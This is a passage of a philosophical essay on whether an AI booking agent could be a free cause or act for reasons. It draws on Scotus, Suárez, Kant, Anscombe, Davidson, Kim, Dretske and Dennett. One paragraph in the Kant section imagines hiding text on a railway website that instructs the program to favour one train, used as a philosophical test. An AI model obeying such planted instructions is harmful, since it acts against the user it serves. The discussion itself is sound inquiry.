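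A Thomist can answer that happiness is an unusual end, because no particular thing amounts to complete happiness, so a person can always find a reason against pursuing money, speed or even health. Aquinas says that a physician, as a physician, takes health for granted as an end, but that someone responsible for the good of a soul may have to choose between health and sickness. The goal of booking a cheap ticket leaves much less room for choice. How much less depends on how far the program will question the goal on the user's behalf, for example by asking whether saving £75 is worth missing her interview.

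The Vatican's claims about responsibility do not depend on the outcome of this argument. It says that only a human being can exercise freedom in a decision and accept the consequences, and it wants people to remain accountable at every stage of using AI. If the slow train makes the user miss her interview, the Vatican would hold accountable the people who designed, supplied and used the program, even if the program had compared the trains carefully.

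## Free causes and necessary causes in Scotus, Suárez and Kant

Aquinas based human freedom on reason, because he thought reason could reach opposite conclusions about a particular act. John Duns Scotus (1265/66–1308), a Scottish Franciscan, thought reason could not make us free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* traces their disagreement partly to a difference about time. Aquinas seems to be thinking of someone who wants one thing now because her intellect presents it as good, and may want another later, when her intellect presents that as good. For Scotus, she is free only if, at the moment she wills the first thing, she could will the second instead.

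A traveller might choose the slow train at nine o'clock, then remember her interview at five past and switch to the fast one. She chose each train at some point, but this doesn't show that she could have chosen either one at nine.

### Scotus on nature and will

Scotus accepts Aristotle's division of powers into rational and non-rational ones, but he changes what it means. He does this in a question on the ninth book of the *Metaphysics*, which Cruz González Ayesta translated into Spanish in *Naturaleza y voluntad* (2007). He holds that powers differ most basically in how they produce their acts, and that there are only two ways. A nature is determined of itself to act, so it cannot fail to act unless something outside prevents it. A will, which is not determined of itself, can perform an act or the opposite act, and can also act or not act.

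Scotus concludes that a natural cause with opposite effects is as determined as one with a single effect. The sun, for example, softens wax and hardens mud, but it can't withhold either effect from suitable material in front of it. By this standard, the huge range of text that a language model can write does not show that it is a free cause. The test is whether the model could withhold or change its output when the input and everything else stayed the same.

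He also argues that the agent has this power at the moment of acting. Suppose a woman's choice to sit down is contingent, meaning it could have failed to happen. It must be contingent while it exists, because before then there was no choice to be contingent. An effect is contingent only because its cause could have done the opposite. So at the instant she wills to sit, she must be able to will the opposite, though she can't will both together. A determinist can accept this account of what a contingent choice requires and still deny that anyone makes one.

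### Why the intellect counts as nature

Surprisingly, Scotus classes the intellect with fire as a necessary cause. Someone who follows a proof can't decide to disagree with its conclusion, or make herself believe that two and two are five. She can stop thinking about arithmetic, but she does that by her will. Scotus accepts Aristotle's point that the same knowledge covers health and disease, but adds that the intellect produces this knowledge just as necessarily as it produces knowledge of a single thing.

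Aristotle argued that a doctor's knowledge can't act alone, and Scotus concludes from this that the intellect by itself is an incomplete rational power. The intellect presents both options but cannot settle on one, so something else has to. Scotus calls the will rational in the proper sense, because it acts with reason and can determine itself to either option.

Scotus then imagines a creature with an intellect and the lower powers, such as the senses, but no will. He thinks no such creature is possible, but says that everything it did would happen in the manner of nature. A machine that reasoned perfectly would be very like it. Suppose a booking program always identified the option with the best reasons behind it and took it, giving the right weight to £75 and to a one o'clock interview every time. Scotus would still class it with fire as a natural cause, because it could only follow its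 conclusion, and better reasoning would not change that. His basic division puts determined causes under nature whether or not they act from reasons.

On his account, a human will can reject a correct verdict. In a passage González Ginocchio and Lecón quote in *Praxis, libertad y afecciones* (2022), the will then keeps the intellect from dwelling on the verdict by turning it towards arguments for the other side, even bad ones, or towards some unrelated subject, so that the person feels less remorse. If she keeps choosing a bad end, her intellect becomes practised at finding ways to reach it.

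Such cases may be rare. One of the Gifford Lectures argues that Scotus is hardly a voluntarist (someone who gives the will priority over the intellect), because he thinks the will always or almost always acts as the intellect directs. If so, a free person and a perfect reasoner would behave alike nearly all the time, so an observer could not tell them apart by counting how often each followed the best reason.

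Scotus also thinks that the will has two basic inclinations, one towards what is advantageous and one towards what is just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies the first with what Aquinas considered the whole will, an appetite for happiness guided by the intellect. He borrows an imaginary angel from the earlier theologian Anselm that has only this inclination. However intelligent the angel was, it could not help wanting its own advantage, and so would not be free. A program that can only pursue the highest score resembles this angel. A programmer could give it a second aim, such as fairness to other passengers, but if fixed weights settled every conflict between the aims, the program would still be a natural cause.

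### Indeterminacy from lack and from abundance

Scotus explains how the will can act when nothing determines it beforehand by distinguishing two senses of "undetermined". Matter without a form is undetermined because it lacks something. A lump of bronze could become a statue or a bowl, but it stays a lump until somebody shapes it. The will is undetermined because it has more than enough. It already has everything it needs for either act, so it can determine itself.

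Scotus gives the example of a fire, which needs nothing else to make it heat. He sees no reason why it should lose this ability if it kept all its heat and also gained the full power of cold. He admits that the example is imperfect, since a fire with both powers would still act by nature. He adds that if every undetermined cause needed something else to determine it, God, the least determined cause of all, could do nothing.

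Both kinds of case have rough counterparts in a language model. Before training, its weights could become those of a translator or a booking program, and training supplies what they lack. After training, the model has what it needs to produce a call for either ticket, which looks more like abundance. But the user's request and the prices determine which call it produces, together with a random number from outside the model if sampling is random. For Scotus, an abundance of abilities is freedom only if the cause can also determine itself to use one of them.

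González Ginocchio and Lecón quote Scotus's view that a habit inclines the will without fixing its act. Scotus thinks a person with habits can still act freely, because the will is the principal cause of the act and the habit is only a secondary one. A model's trained tendencies might be compared with habits, but they belong to the same weights that produce the output, and nobody has identified a further power in the model that could go along with them or resist them.

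### Suárez's definition of a free cause

Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit, discusses the definition of a free cause as one that can act or not act when everything required for acting is in place, in the nineteenth of his *Metaphysical Disputations*. His "necessary" causes are what we have been calling determined causes. A fire on the far side of the room doesn't heat the pan, but this doesn't make the fire free, because one of the requirements for heating the pan, being near it, is missing.

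The definition depends on what we count as a requirement. The requirements include the intellect's judgement that the thing is worth doing. For Suárez, a person can have that judgement clearly in mind and still not act on it. The act of willing can't be a requirement, because nobody could hold back from an act she was already performing. Suárez places the freedom in the desiring itself, whereas Ross's Aristotle counted desire among the requirements.

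*Suárez on the Will as a Two-Way Power* (2026) gives the example of someone who meets a beggar, realises she can easily spare some money and concludes that she should give it. According to Suárez, she can refuse to follow this judgement without first replacing it with another and without any passion clouding her mind.

Like Scotus, Suárez denies that the intellect is free. It has to assent to whatever is clearly true. When a question is unclear, it doesn't assent, but only because it doesn't yet have sufficient grounds. The paper compares the intellect to a machine for forming judgements. A judgement gives the will an occasion to act, but only the will produces an act of willing.

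Suárez, like Aquinas, argues that the will can refuse any created thing because each is good only in part. A goal attracts the will by being good, but a goal that is only partly good doesn't compel it. Chocolate, for example, is delicious but full of sugar, so the will can be drawn to it and still refuse it. The only good the will cannot refuse is God as the blessed see him in heaven.

To apply the definition to the booking program, we list the request, the prices, the weights, the code and any random number the code uses. Given all of these and a computer that works normally, the program buys the slow ticket. If we leave out the random number, either purchase may still be possible, but then a requirement is missing, as with the fire across the room. A program that met Suárez's standard could rank the slow train first, have everything it needed to buy the ticket, and still not buy it. An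 engineer would look for the line of code responsible, and if she found one, the program would be a necessary cause.

### Kant's two kinds of causality

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) applied this division to a world that physics seemed to describe completely. His *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) sets out several antinomies, pairs of opposed claims that both appear provable. The third concerns two kinds of causality. In causality according to nature, every event follows by a rule from an earlier state. Causality through freedom is the power to begin a series of events without an earlier cause determining that beginning.

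The argument that freedom must exist starts from the demand for a complete explanation. If nature is the only kind of causality, every cause is itself an event with an earlier cause. The series then has no beginning, so no event is ever completely explained. The opposing argument is that a free beginning would have no lawful connection with what came before it, and experience would lose the order that lets us tell it from a dream. Kant's example of a free beginning is getting up from his chair. In time, this event only continues an earlier series, but if he gets up freely, his decision starts a new one.

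Kant's solution distinguishes things as they appear to us, which are in time and governed by the laws of nature, from things as they are in themselves, which might not be in time. The same act could then have natural causes as an appearance and a free cause as it is in itself. Kant claims to have shown only that this is not a contradiction, and his solution does not help anyone who rejects the distinction.

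In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785; translated by Thomas Abbott in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*), Kant draws the distinction differently. Everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, that is, on principles. Kant calls this capacity a will. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without any idea of that law, whereas someone who returns a borrowed book because she thinks people should return what they borrow is acting on her idea of a rule.

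A language-model agent is an awkward case. The laws of physics govern its hardware, and the hardware does not represent them. But the agent may also be given an instruction, such as "choose the cheapest train that arrives before one o'clock", and rewriting that instruction may change which ticket it buys. If so, the agent acts on a representation of a rule, at least in a minimal sense. For Kant, a rational being must also understand the rule as something it has reason to follow, and be able to ask whether the rule is a good one. Rewriting the instruction doesn't test whether the agent can do either.

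### The turnspit

Even if the agent did understand its rule, Kant would not call it free on that ground alone. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argues that an act is not free merely because its causes lie inside whatever acts. People call a clock's movement free in this sense because the clock moves its own hands. Kant thinks it makes no difference whether the inner causes are springs or thoughts. If each thought follows from earlier ones by a law of nature, the person is still part of a mechanism. He takes from Leibniz the name "spiritual automaton" for something that ideas drive in this way. It would have only "the freedom of a turnspit", a device that turns roasting meat over a fire by itself once wound up.

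Kant's reason is that whatever happens now follows from something earlier, and the past is no longer in anyone's power. So if earlier states determine what a person does, she has no control over those states when she acts, whether they are inside or outside her. He calls the compatibilist answer a "wretched subterfuge".

This limits what research on a model's internal workings could prove. Suppose researchers found that the booking program contains a state that represents the price difference, and that this state made it buy the slow ticket. This would be about the best evidence a defender of machine agency could hope for, but Kant could accept all of it and reply that the program is a spiritual automaton. He even compares a wholly determined person to the mechanical figures that Jacques de Vaucanson built in eighteenth-century France. Self-consciousness would make such a person a thinking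 automaton, but she would be wrong to take her awareness of acting spontaneously for freedom.

Kant seems to set a lower standard for freedom in one passage of the first *Critique*, where he says that we know practical freedom through experience. If he meant an ordinary ability to resist impulses and act on reasons, a physical system might have it. Geismann argues against this reading in *On the Role of Freedom in Kant's (Moral) Philosophy* and denies that Kant's concept of freedom there is naturalised. If Geismann is right, the passage doesn't make Kant's standard easier for a machine to meet.

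### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant thinks we can make decisions without settling any of this. The *Groundwork* argues that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom, meaning that it has to regard itself as free when it acts. He begins with judgement. To judge at all, a person has to regard her own reason as the source of her judgements. If she learned that a drug was producing her conclusion, she would stop treating it as one she had reached by reasoning. Kant thinks the same applies when she uses reason to decide what to do.

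A friend who knows the traveller's habits may predict that she will take the slow train. The prediction may be correct, but it is not a reason to take that train, so she still has to compare the two trains, even if she is a convinced determinist. Kant concludes that any being that can act only under the idea of freedom is really free from a practical point of view, because the laws that would bind a free being also bind it. He does not claim that this proves freedom as a theoretical matter, and the traveller's need to treat both trains as open choices doesn't show that they are.

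To act under the idea of freedom, a machine would have to judge and to regard its judgements as its own. Planning software that compares two train tickets works out what would follow from buying each, so it treats both purchases as possible, but it needs no view of itself to do this. A harder test would be to hide text on the railway's website instructing the program to favour the fast train. If the program detected that the text had influenced its comparison, discarded the result and compared the trains again, it would be treating that influence as foreign to its reasoning. But an ordinary security filter could also delete the text, so the tester would need to try influences that nobody had designed a filter to catch.

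### Does this make freedom inexplicable?

Critics have long complained that accounts like Scotus's leave free choice a mystery. This is the same problem about luck that libertarians face. If the traveller could have chosen either train even if everything beforehand had been the same, they argue, her wish to save money doesn't explain why she chose the slow one.

Scotus answers first that every explanation stops somewhere. A hot thing heats because it is hot, and the will wills because it is a will. He supports this by arguing that a contingent statement can't follow from necessary statements alone, so any explanation of a contingent choice has to include another contingent fact. For example, someone might want the slow train because she wants to save money, and want to save money because she wants a holiday. The series of explanations either goes on forever or ends with a contingent fact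 that nothing further explains.

The logic is sound, but it does not show that she controlled the last fact in the series. A physicist who believes in chance could say the same about a radium atom that decays at noon. The comparison with heat is also weaker than it looks, because "the will wills" doesn't let us predict which train she will choose in the way that "hot things heat" lets us predict what will happen to the pan.

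His second answer is that a person who is willing something experiences that she could refrain from willing it or reject it. This experience is probably why most people believe in free will. But she might have the same experience if causes she was unaware of had determined her choice. Reports of this experience are even weaker evidence about machines, because a language model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I could have chosen otherwise" whether or not it experiences anything.

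Scotus's boldest reply is that it is foolish to apply general rules about causes to the will, because people drew those rules from causes that are not wills. He argues that the will could determine itself even though nothing else in nature does, since there is no contradiction in a created cause having this power. If he is right, we still need evidence that a particular creature has it. We also need some further reason to think that a computer could not have it.

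Suárez's account does better at explaining why someone refuses a thing, since she can point to what is wrong with it. It has more trouble explaining why she would knowingly take the worse of two things. For example, she might judge fruit to be better than chocolate but take the chocolate, with no craving or habit pushing her. Suárez thinks it probable, though not certain, that the will can do this, because the chocolate is still good to some degree. He compares this choice to God's creation of the world, since God did not have to create the best possible one. *Suárez on the Will as a Two-Way Power* concludes that she has some ground for her choice but no rational one, as she can explain it only by saying that she wanted the chocolate.

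Kant agrees that we can't explain freedom, because to explain an event is to trace it to earlier causes according to a law. A free beginning has no such causes, so explaining it would show that it was not free. The most philosophers can do is answer people who claim that freedom is impossible. In his preface to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that we know freedom is possible, without having insight into it, because the moral law requires it and we are aware of the moral law.

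Kant's example is a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he admits without hesitation that he could, because he knows he ought to. This is more persuasive than Scotus's appeal to experience, because all the man's fears incline him to lie. A compatibilist can still reply that "he could refuse" means only that he would refuse if he cared enough about the innocent person, and that may be all the ability that morality requires.

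### The same arguments applied to people

If human beings are physical systems, all of these accounts threaten human freedom as much as machine freedom. Suppose the state of a woman's brain and everything that reaches it from outside together determine which ticket she buys. Scotus would then have to count her as a natural cause, and Suárez as a necessary one. If some events in her brain happen by chance, more than one purchase might be possible, but chance would not give her the power to determine herself. So the fact that a program consists of weights and arithmetic does not by itself distinguish it from her. To distinguish them, one has to show either that a person is more than a physical system, or that some physical systems determine themselves but computers do not.

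Kant accepts the comparison for everything we can observe. If we knew all of a man's motives and everything that would act on them, Kant writes, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse. Yet we could still maintain that he was free, because his character as it appears in time might depend on what he is in himself. By this argument, a predictable machine could be free too. Kant infers that the man is free from the man's awareness that he ought to refuse to lie. We have that awareness directly only in our own case. We attribute it to other people because they are like us, and a program that learned to write about duty from human texts resembles us much less.

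## Whether one output can have both a reason and a mechanical cause

Kant could give one act both a natural cause and a free one because he put the free cause outside time. Philosophers who reject that solution must locate reasons among the events in a brain or a computer. When the booking program buys a ticket for the slow train to Edinburgh, its weights, the text it is processing and perhaps a random draw account for every token it writes. Adding "because it was cheaper" then seems to explain nothing further. C. S. Lewis and Norman Malcolm used arguments of this kind against mechanistic accounts of human beings, and the arguments apply at least as well to a machine.

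### Lewis and Anscombe

Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and novelist, argued against naturalism in the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947). Naturalism is the view that nothing exists except nature, a single system that accounts for every event within it. The first edition relied on the rule, quoted in Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. We apply this rule when we dismiss the claim of a man with delirium tremens that the house is full of rats. Lewis argued that if naturalism is true, every thought has causes of this kind, including the belief in naturalism itself.

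Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948, and later reprinted her paper in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1981). She objected that natural causes are non-rational, not irrational. Irrational causes of belief include passion, self-interest and prejudice. A brain tumour is not one of them, and we connect it with irrational beliefs only because we have learned that the two often go together. So the cause of a belief discredits it only if we know that beliefs with such causes are usually unreasonable. By this standard, we can't judge whether a purchase was sensible from learning that arithmetic on weights produced it.

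Anscombe also thought that Lewis had confused several questions that all begin with "why". We can ask whether a written argument proves its conclusion without knowing how its author came to write it. We can ask the author for his reasons. We can also ask what historically led him to his opinion. She held that the reasons he gives make him rational, provided that they are good and really his, whatever caused him to hold the opinion.

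Lewis accepted the point about irrational causes, and for the 1960 edition he replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones. In Smilde's view he kept his original position but argued for it better, by treating reasoning as a fact that naturalists have to explain. The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, distinguishes two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster", the word introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground for believing that he is ill. Every thought is an event and so needs a cause, but it is worth believing only if it has a ground.

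Lewis then asks what grounds have to do with why a belief actually occurs. A ground produces a belief only if the person sees that it is a ground. Its existence isn't enough, since people never draw most of the conclusions open to them. He concludes that an act of knowing must be determined "solely by what is known", and thinks naturalism leaves no room for such acts. He compares knowing to hearing, since I am not hearing anything if a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears.

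Lewis's comparison doesn't support his conclusion. No outside noise helped to cause the ringing, so it isn't hearing. When I hear a bell, my experience may also have a complete physical explanation, but that explanation includes the bell. Likewise, a complete causal explanation of someone's belief that there is a fire rules out knowledge only if it leaves out the fire.

Logic and arithmetic are harder cases, because the fact that one statement implies another is not an event and can't cause a belief the way a ringing bell can. Anscombe came to think her reply to Lewis had missed the depth of the problem. In 1981 she wrote that nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with its occurrence.

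### Does arithmetic move anything in a calculator?

Suppose a pocket calculator adds 1 and 1. Two wires carry the numbers, and its designers read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, so both wires are high. Both wires lead to each of two small circuits. The first circuit gives a high output only when both wires are high, and the second only when exactly one is. The first output is therefore high and the second low, which we read as 10, binary for two. Further circuits light up a 2 on the display. We can fully explain why the 2 appears by describing the voltages and circuits, without mentioning arithmetic.

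Arithmetic explains why 2 is the right answer, but it doesn't cause the current to flow. If we read high voltages as 0 and low ones as 1, the same two circuits would respond to each pair of voltages exactly as before, but their output would now represent the sum plus one, so 1 and 1 would make 3. If a fault made the calculator display 3 under the normal reading, the electrical explanation of the wrong answer would be just as complete as that of the right one. This supports Anscombe's claim that a causal explanation neither shows that an answer is right nor gives reason to doubt it.

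Still, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a device got millions of sums right and arithmetic had nothing to do with it. The engineers connect the device to arithmetic, because they knew how to add and chose circuits whose outputs matched the correct sums. Lewis could fairly ask how the engineers came to grasp arithmetic if their brains are also only circuits. The booking program raises a further difficulty, because no engineer designed the steps from prices to purchases. If price is connected with the purchase in the right way, training must have made the connection.

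### Malcolm's man on the ladder

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, makes a similar argument about action. He imagines a theory of the nervous system that treats the body as a causal system as complete as a petrol engine. Under the theory's laws, which contain no reference to purposes, an organism of a certain structure makes a certain movement whenever it is in a certain neural state.

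Malcolm gives the example of a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat, which the wind has blown onto the roof. If a neural theory gives a sufficient cause for each of the man's movements, Malcolm argues, he would have climbed exactly as he did even if he had not intended to fetch his hat, so his intention would explain nothing. Other philosophers had replied that the two kinds of explanation can't conflict, because neural explanations are about movements and purposive ones are about actions. Malcolm answers that both are meant to explain the same climb.

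Malcolm also thinks that purposive explanations could not rest on neural laws. A link between going without food and feeling hungry might depend on the chemistry of body tissue, and would fail if the chemistry changed. But if a man is set on getting his hat, believes he must climb a ladder to get it, and nothing at all stands in his way, then he climbs. If he didn't, we would deny that he was really set on getting it. Malcolm thinks this is part of what words like "set on" mean, so a discovery about neurons could not show it to be false, and could at most show that the words apply to nobody.

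Malcolm's mistake is to infer that the man would have climbed the ladder even if he had not intended to. The man's neural state may be enough to send him up the ladder, but that doesn't tell us what he would have done without the intention. If his intentions depend on his brain, he probably would not have been in that neural state without the intention. Malcolm removes the intention and keeps the neural state the same, which assumes that the man could be in that state without the intention. Similarly, if the booking program has a goal of saving money, the goal depends on the numbers inside the model. A request for the fastest train would change those numbers as well as the goal.

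Malcolm considers the reply that the intention is identical with a neural state, and objects that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. But to answer him, it is enough that the intention depends on a neural state, which does not require the intention to have a location. A company's debt, for example, depends on what people have signed, even though it has no precise location.

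Malcolm is more persuasive against epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain causes both the intention and the movement while the intention causes nothing. He points out that, on this view, whatever makes people climb ladders might also always make them intend not to climb. A program's explanations of its purchases could likewise be disconnected from what it buys, and only experiments can show whether they are.

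Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, also argued that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. He thought they seem to conflict because we usually look for a mechanism when someone has stopped making sense. For example, we explain a chess computer's good moves by what they achieve, and look for a fault if it starts giving away pieces for nothing, even though its circuits produce the good moves too.

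*Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* says that Dennett tried to secure the compatibility of reasons and mechanical causes by developing a systematic conception of intentional explanation. He needed one because an explanation can be compatible with physics without being true. For example, the claim that a stone falls because it wants to reach the ground contradicts nothing in physics. We also need to know what makes such an explanation true.

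### Davidson's climber

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if the reason causes the action. He thought nothing else could distinguish the reason someone acted on from other good reasons she had but did not act on. He used "reason" to mean a pair of states, such as wanting to save money and believing that this ticket will save it.

Anscombe denied that people make causal statements when they give their reasons. She described reasons as what we get from someone when we ask him to explain himself, although she allowed that we may doubt his answer and press him further. This account works tolerably well for people but is much less useful for a program that can print a plausible explanation of any purchase, so Davidson's requirement is safer for machines.

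Davidson also avoided Malcolm's conflict by holding that each mental event is a physical event under another description. On this view, the man's wanting his hat and a certain event in his brain are one cause, not two competing ones.

However, Davidson himself showed that a reason can cause the right movement without making it an intentional action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he didn't drop his partner intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson said the reason must cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

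The same thing could happen in software. Suppose the request to save money makes the model write a comparison so long that the model uses up the steps the software allows. The software then buys a ticket for whichever train has the most free seats, which happens to be the slow one. The goal of saving money caused the purchase, and the purchase saved money, but the software didn't buy the ticket in order to save money.

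One promising answer is that a reason has to keep guiding the action. If the climber had been letting go deliberately, he could have tightened his grip when he heard that his partner was about to reach a ledge. But his hand trembles regardless of such news, and the software's default stays the same regardless of prices.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, thought that accounts like Davidson's still left the mental side of an event with no work to do. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, summarises Kim's argument as one of the main challenges to the idea that mental states cause actions. Applied to the booking program, it goes like this:

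1. The call that buys the ticket is a physical event, and it has a sufficient physical cause in the state of the computer.
2. The goal of saving money is not identical with any physical state, because machines of quite different construction could have that goal.
3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.
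4. So the goal does not cause the purchase.

Kim responded by giving up the second premise where he could and reducing mental states to physical ones. List and the philosopher Peter Menzies question what the argument means by a cause. They say that causes in psychology, medicine and the social sciences are states that make a difference to their effects. For List, a mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if it meets two counterfactual conditions. The person would not perform the action without the mental state, and she would perform it if she had that state in other similar circumstances. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee meets both conditions as a cause of his raising his arm.

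We can apply the same tests to the program's goal. The table below shows what three programs would buy if we made each change on its own. In the original case, all three buy a ticket for the slow train.

| Change | Buys the slow train to save money | Buys the first train listed | Runs out of steps when asked to save money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the fastest train | Fast | Slow | Fast |
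| The user asks for "the least expensive" train | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| The website lists the fast train first | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| The two trains swap prices | Fast | Slow | Slow |

The first row removes the goal of saving money, which tests the first counterfactual. The second and third rows test the second by keeping the goal and changing something that shouldn't matter to it. The goal is a difference-making cause in the first program but not in the second program.

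Unlike the goal, the computer's exact physical state fails the first counterfactual, although it was sufficient for the purchase. If the user had typed an extra full stop, many numbers inside the model would have been slightly different, but the first program would still have bought the ticket for the slow train. List and Menzies call this realization-insensitivity, because the effect doesn't depend on which physical state realises the goal. Whether a real program has this property is an empirical question. If an extra full stop often changed which ticket the program bought, its goal would no longer be the difference-maker.

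The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a related defence of purposive explanation in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A program might likewise save money by splitting a journey into two tickets, using a railcard or leaving an hour later. These purchases involve quite different tokens and tool calls, but they have in common that each lowers the cost.

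A program that chooses by random draw and buys the slow ticket eighty times out of a hundred doesn't meet the second counterfactual in List's definition as it stands, because having the goal doesn't guarantee the purchase. The obvious fix is to require only that the goal make the purchase much more probable.

Kim's supporters can object that making a difference isn't the same as producing an effect, and that only voltages produce the signal that leaves the computer. But by that standard voltages may not be causes either, since they depend on the behaviour of particles. If only the lowest level of nature contains causes, a calculator's circuits don't cause its display to light up, which hardly anyone would accept.

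The last column of the table shows a different problem. The program that runs out of steps passes both of List's tests, even though saving money isn't its reason for choosing the slow train. Its choice differs from the first program's only when the prices are swapped. A test for acting on a reason therefore has to change what the program takes the facts to be while keeping its goal the same.

Passing that test too would still not make the program a free cause. Gregg Caruso, who denies that anyone has free will, grants in a published debate with List that intentions sometimes cause actions. He argues that we still lack free will because factors beyond our control ultimately produce who we are and what we do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, Anscombe also treated rationality and freedom as separate questions. She told Lewis that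 rational thought can have a complete causal explanation, but she thought her freedom would be an illusion if processes outside her control physically predetermined her movements. She avoided that conclusion by denying that causes always necessitate their effects.

### Dretske on what learning adds

The American philosopher Fred Dretske raised a worry about mental states using the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings mean something, but the glass would have shattered even if they had been nonsense. Similarly, a state in someone's brain might be about butterflies and might cause her to move, but its being about butterflies might have nothing to do with why she moves.

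Dretske thought that learning can connect a reason with a mechanical cause. Suppose a young jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and gets sick. Before the meal, seeing a monarch already produced a particular state in the jay's brain, so that state indicated monarchs, but it didn't make the bird turn away. After the meal, it does. Learning gave the state this effect because the state indicated monarchs. If it had indicated pebbles instead, the illness would not have taught the jay to avoid food when in that state. So what the state indicates is part of why it makes the jay turn away.

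Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. The triggering cause makes the jay turn away now, and the structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. In a thermostat, a metal strip that bends with the temperature switches the boiler on. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, so the reason for the connection was hers. Dretske also excluded inherited instincts from the behaviour that an animal's own reasons explain. Natural selection may explain why the surviving birds have a certain reflex, but nothing the individual bird has learned explains why the reflex works as it does.

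Training a language model looks more like the jay's learning than like either of these. Suppose that, during the reward stage, some state inside the model tends to occur when one ticket is cheaper, and slightly raises the probability of buying that ticket. Graders prefer the cheaper purchases, so the algorithm strengthens the state's influence. It does so because the state tends to occur with low prices, although no developer chose the state or knew that it existed. List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, similarly argues that a model trained only to predict text might acquire states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction.

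Training can connect the purchase to any internal state that regularly accompanied good grades. If the cheaper train nearly always came first in the training examples, the algorithm could just as easily strengthen a state that indicates first place in a list as one that indicates the lower price. Similarly, the jay will refuse the viceroy as well as the monarch, because the two butterflies look alike.

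Copying raises another difficulty, because the program that books the ticket runs on a copy of the weights that has never been through training. Dretske's account depends on history, so if a computer fault produced a file with the same numbers, a program running on that file would buy the same tickets but wouldn't buy them for reasons. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. The ordinary copy is in a better position, because its numbers result from training.

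Lewis would object to the whole approach. In the revised chapter he argues that repeated experience can train a man to expect fire when he sees smoke, but that it trained people to expect all swans to be white in the same way. For Lewis, reasoning begins when someone infers that smoke and fire are probably connected and tries to find out how. He imagines a creature whose likes and dislikes match what is useful and dangerous so exactly that it manages as well as we do without reasoning. On this view, training could make a program always prefer low fares without giving it a reason to buy any ticket.

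We can test part of this objection with a case where the lower fare leads to a higher total cost. Suppose the £35 train arrives so late that the user will need a £90 hotel room, while the £110 train arrives early enough that she won't. A program trained only to prefer low fares would buy the £35 ticket. One that added the price of the hotel, got £125, and bought the £110 ticket instead would be responding to the reason for preferring low fares, which is to save money. Lewis would still ask whether the program saw that £125 is more than £110 or had only been conditioned to avoid the larger number.

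## The intentional stance and its tests

Dennett's theory of belief leaves little room for Lewis's question about whether the program really sees which total is larger. On this theory, if we can predict the program reliably and in detail by treating it as something that wants to save money and knows which total is lower, then it does have that desire and that knowledge.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

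Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would use the laws of physics and the exact state of the machine to calculate how it would respond to her own move. This would work in principle, but the details would overwhelm anybody. From the design stance, she would ignore the hardware and follow the program's instructions, which would give her the right move as long as nothing was broken. From the intentional stance, she would assume that the computer has the goal of winning and knows where the pieces are, and then work out the best move.

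Each stance requires more assumptions than the one before. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional prediction also fails if the program is badly designed, because the opponent expects a good move and the computer plays a poor one. But the intentional stance saves her a great deal of work. Dennett (1981) estimates in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so she can rule out most moves even when she can't predict the exact one. He thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the code. An opponent could then use only the intentional stance, although an engineer repairing the machine would still need the physical one.

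The 1981 paper describes how to make such a prediction. We first assume the system has the beliefs it ought to have, which are the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. We then assume it has the desires it ought to have, and work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. A man might falsely believe there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. Similarly, if the timetable search returns an out-of-date fare, we should expect the booking program to act as if that fare were correct.

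The method relies on the system being well designed for its goals. Dennett imagines visiting a planet whose creatures look nothing like us. If natural selection produced them, they will mostly respond to food and danger in ways that suit their needs, so a visitor who worked out those needs could start to predict their behavior. Training by reward gives a similar reason to expect sensible purchases from a booking program, but only on tasks fairly close to its training tasks. The design stance is less useful for the booking program than it was for chess programs, because no engineer designed the steps from prices to a purchase.

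### What Dennett claims about belief

In 1971 Dennett cautiously held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. He dismissed doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs, since it could meet his definition without having any. Its opponent would make the same predictions whether she spoke of its beliefs or of its stored information.

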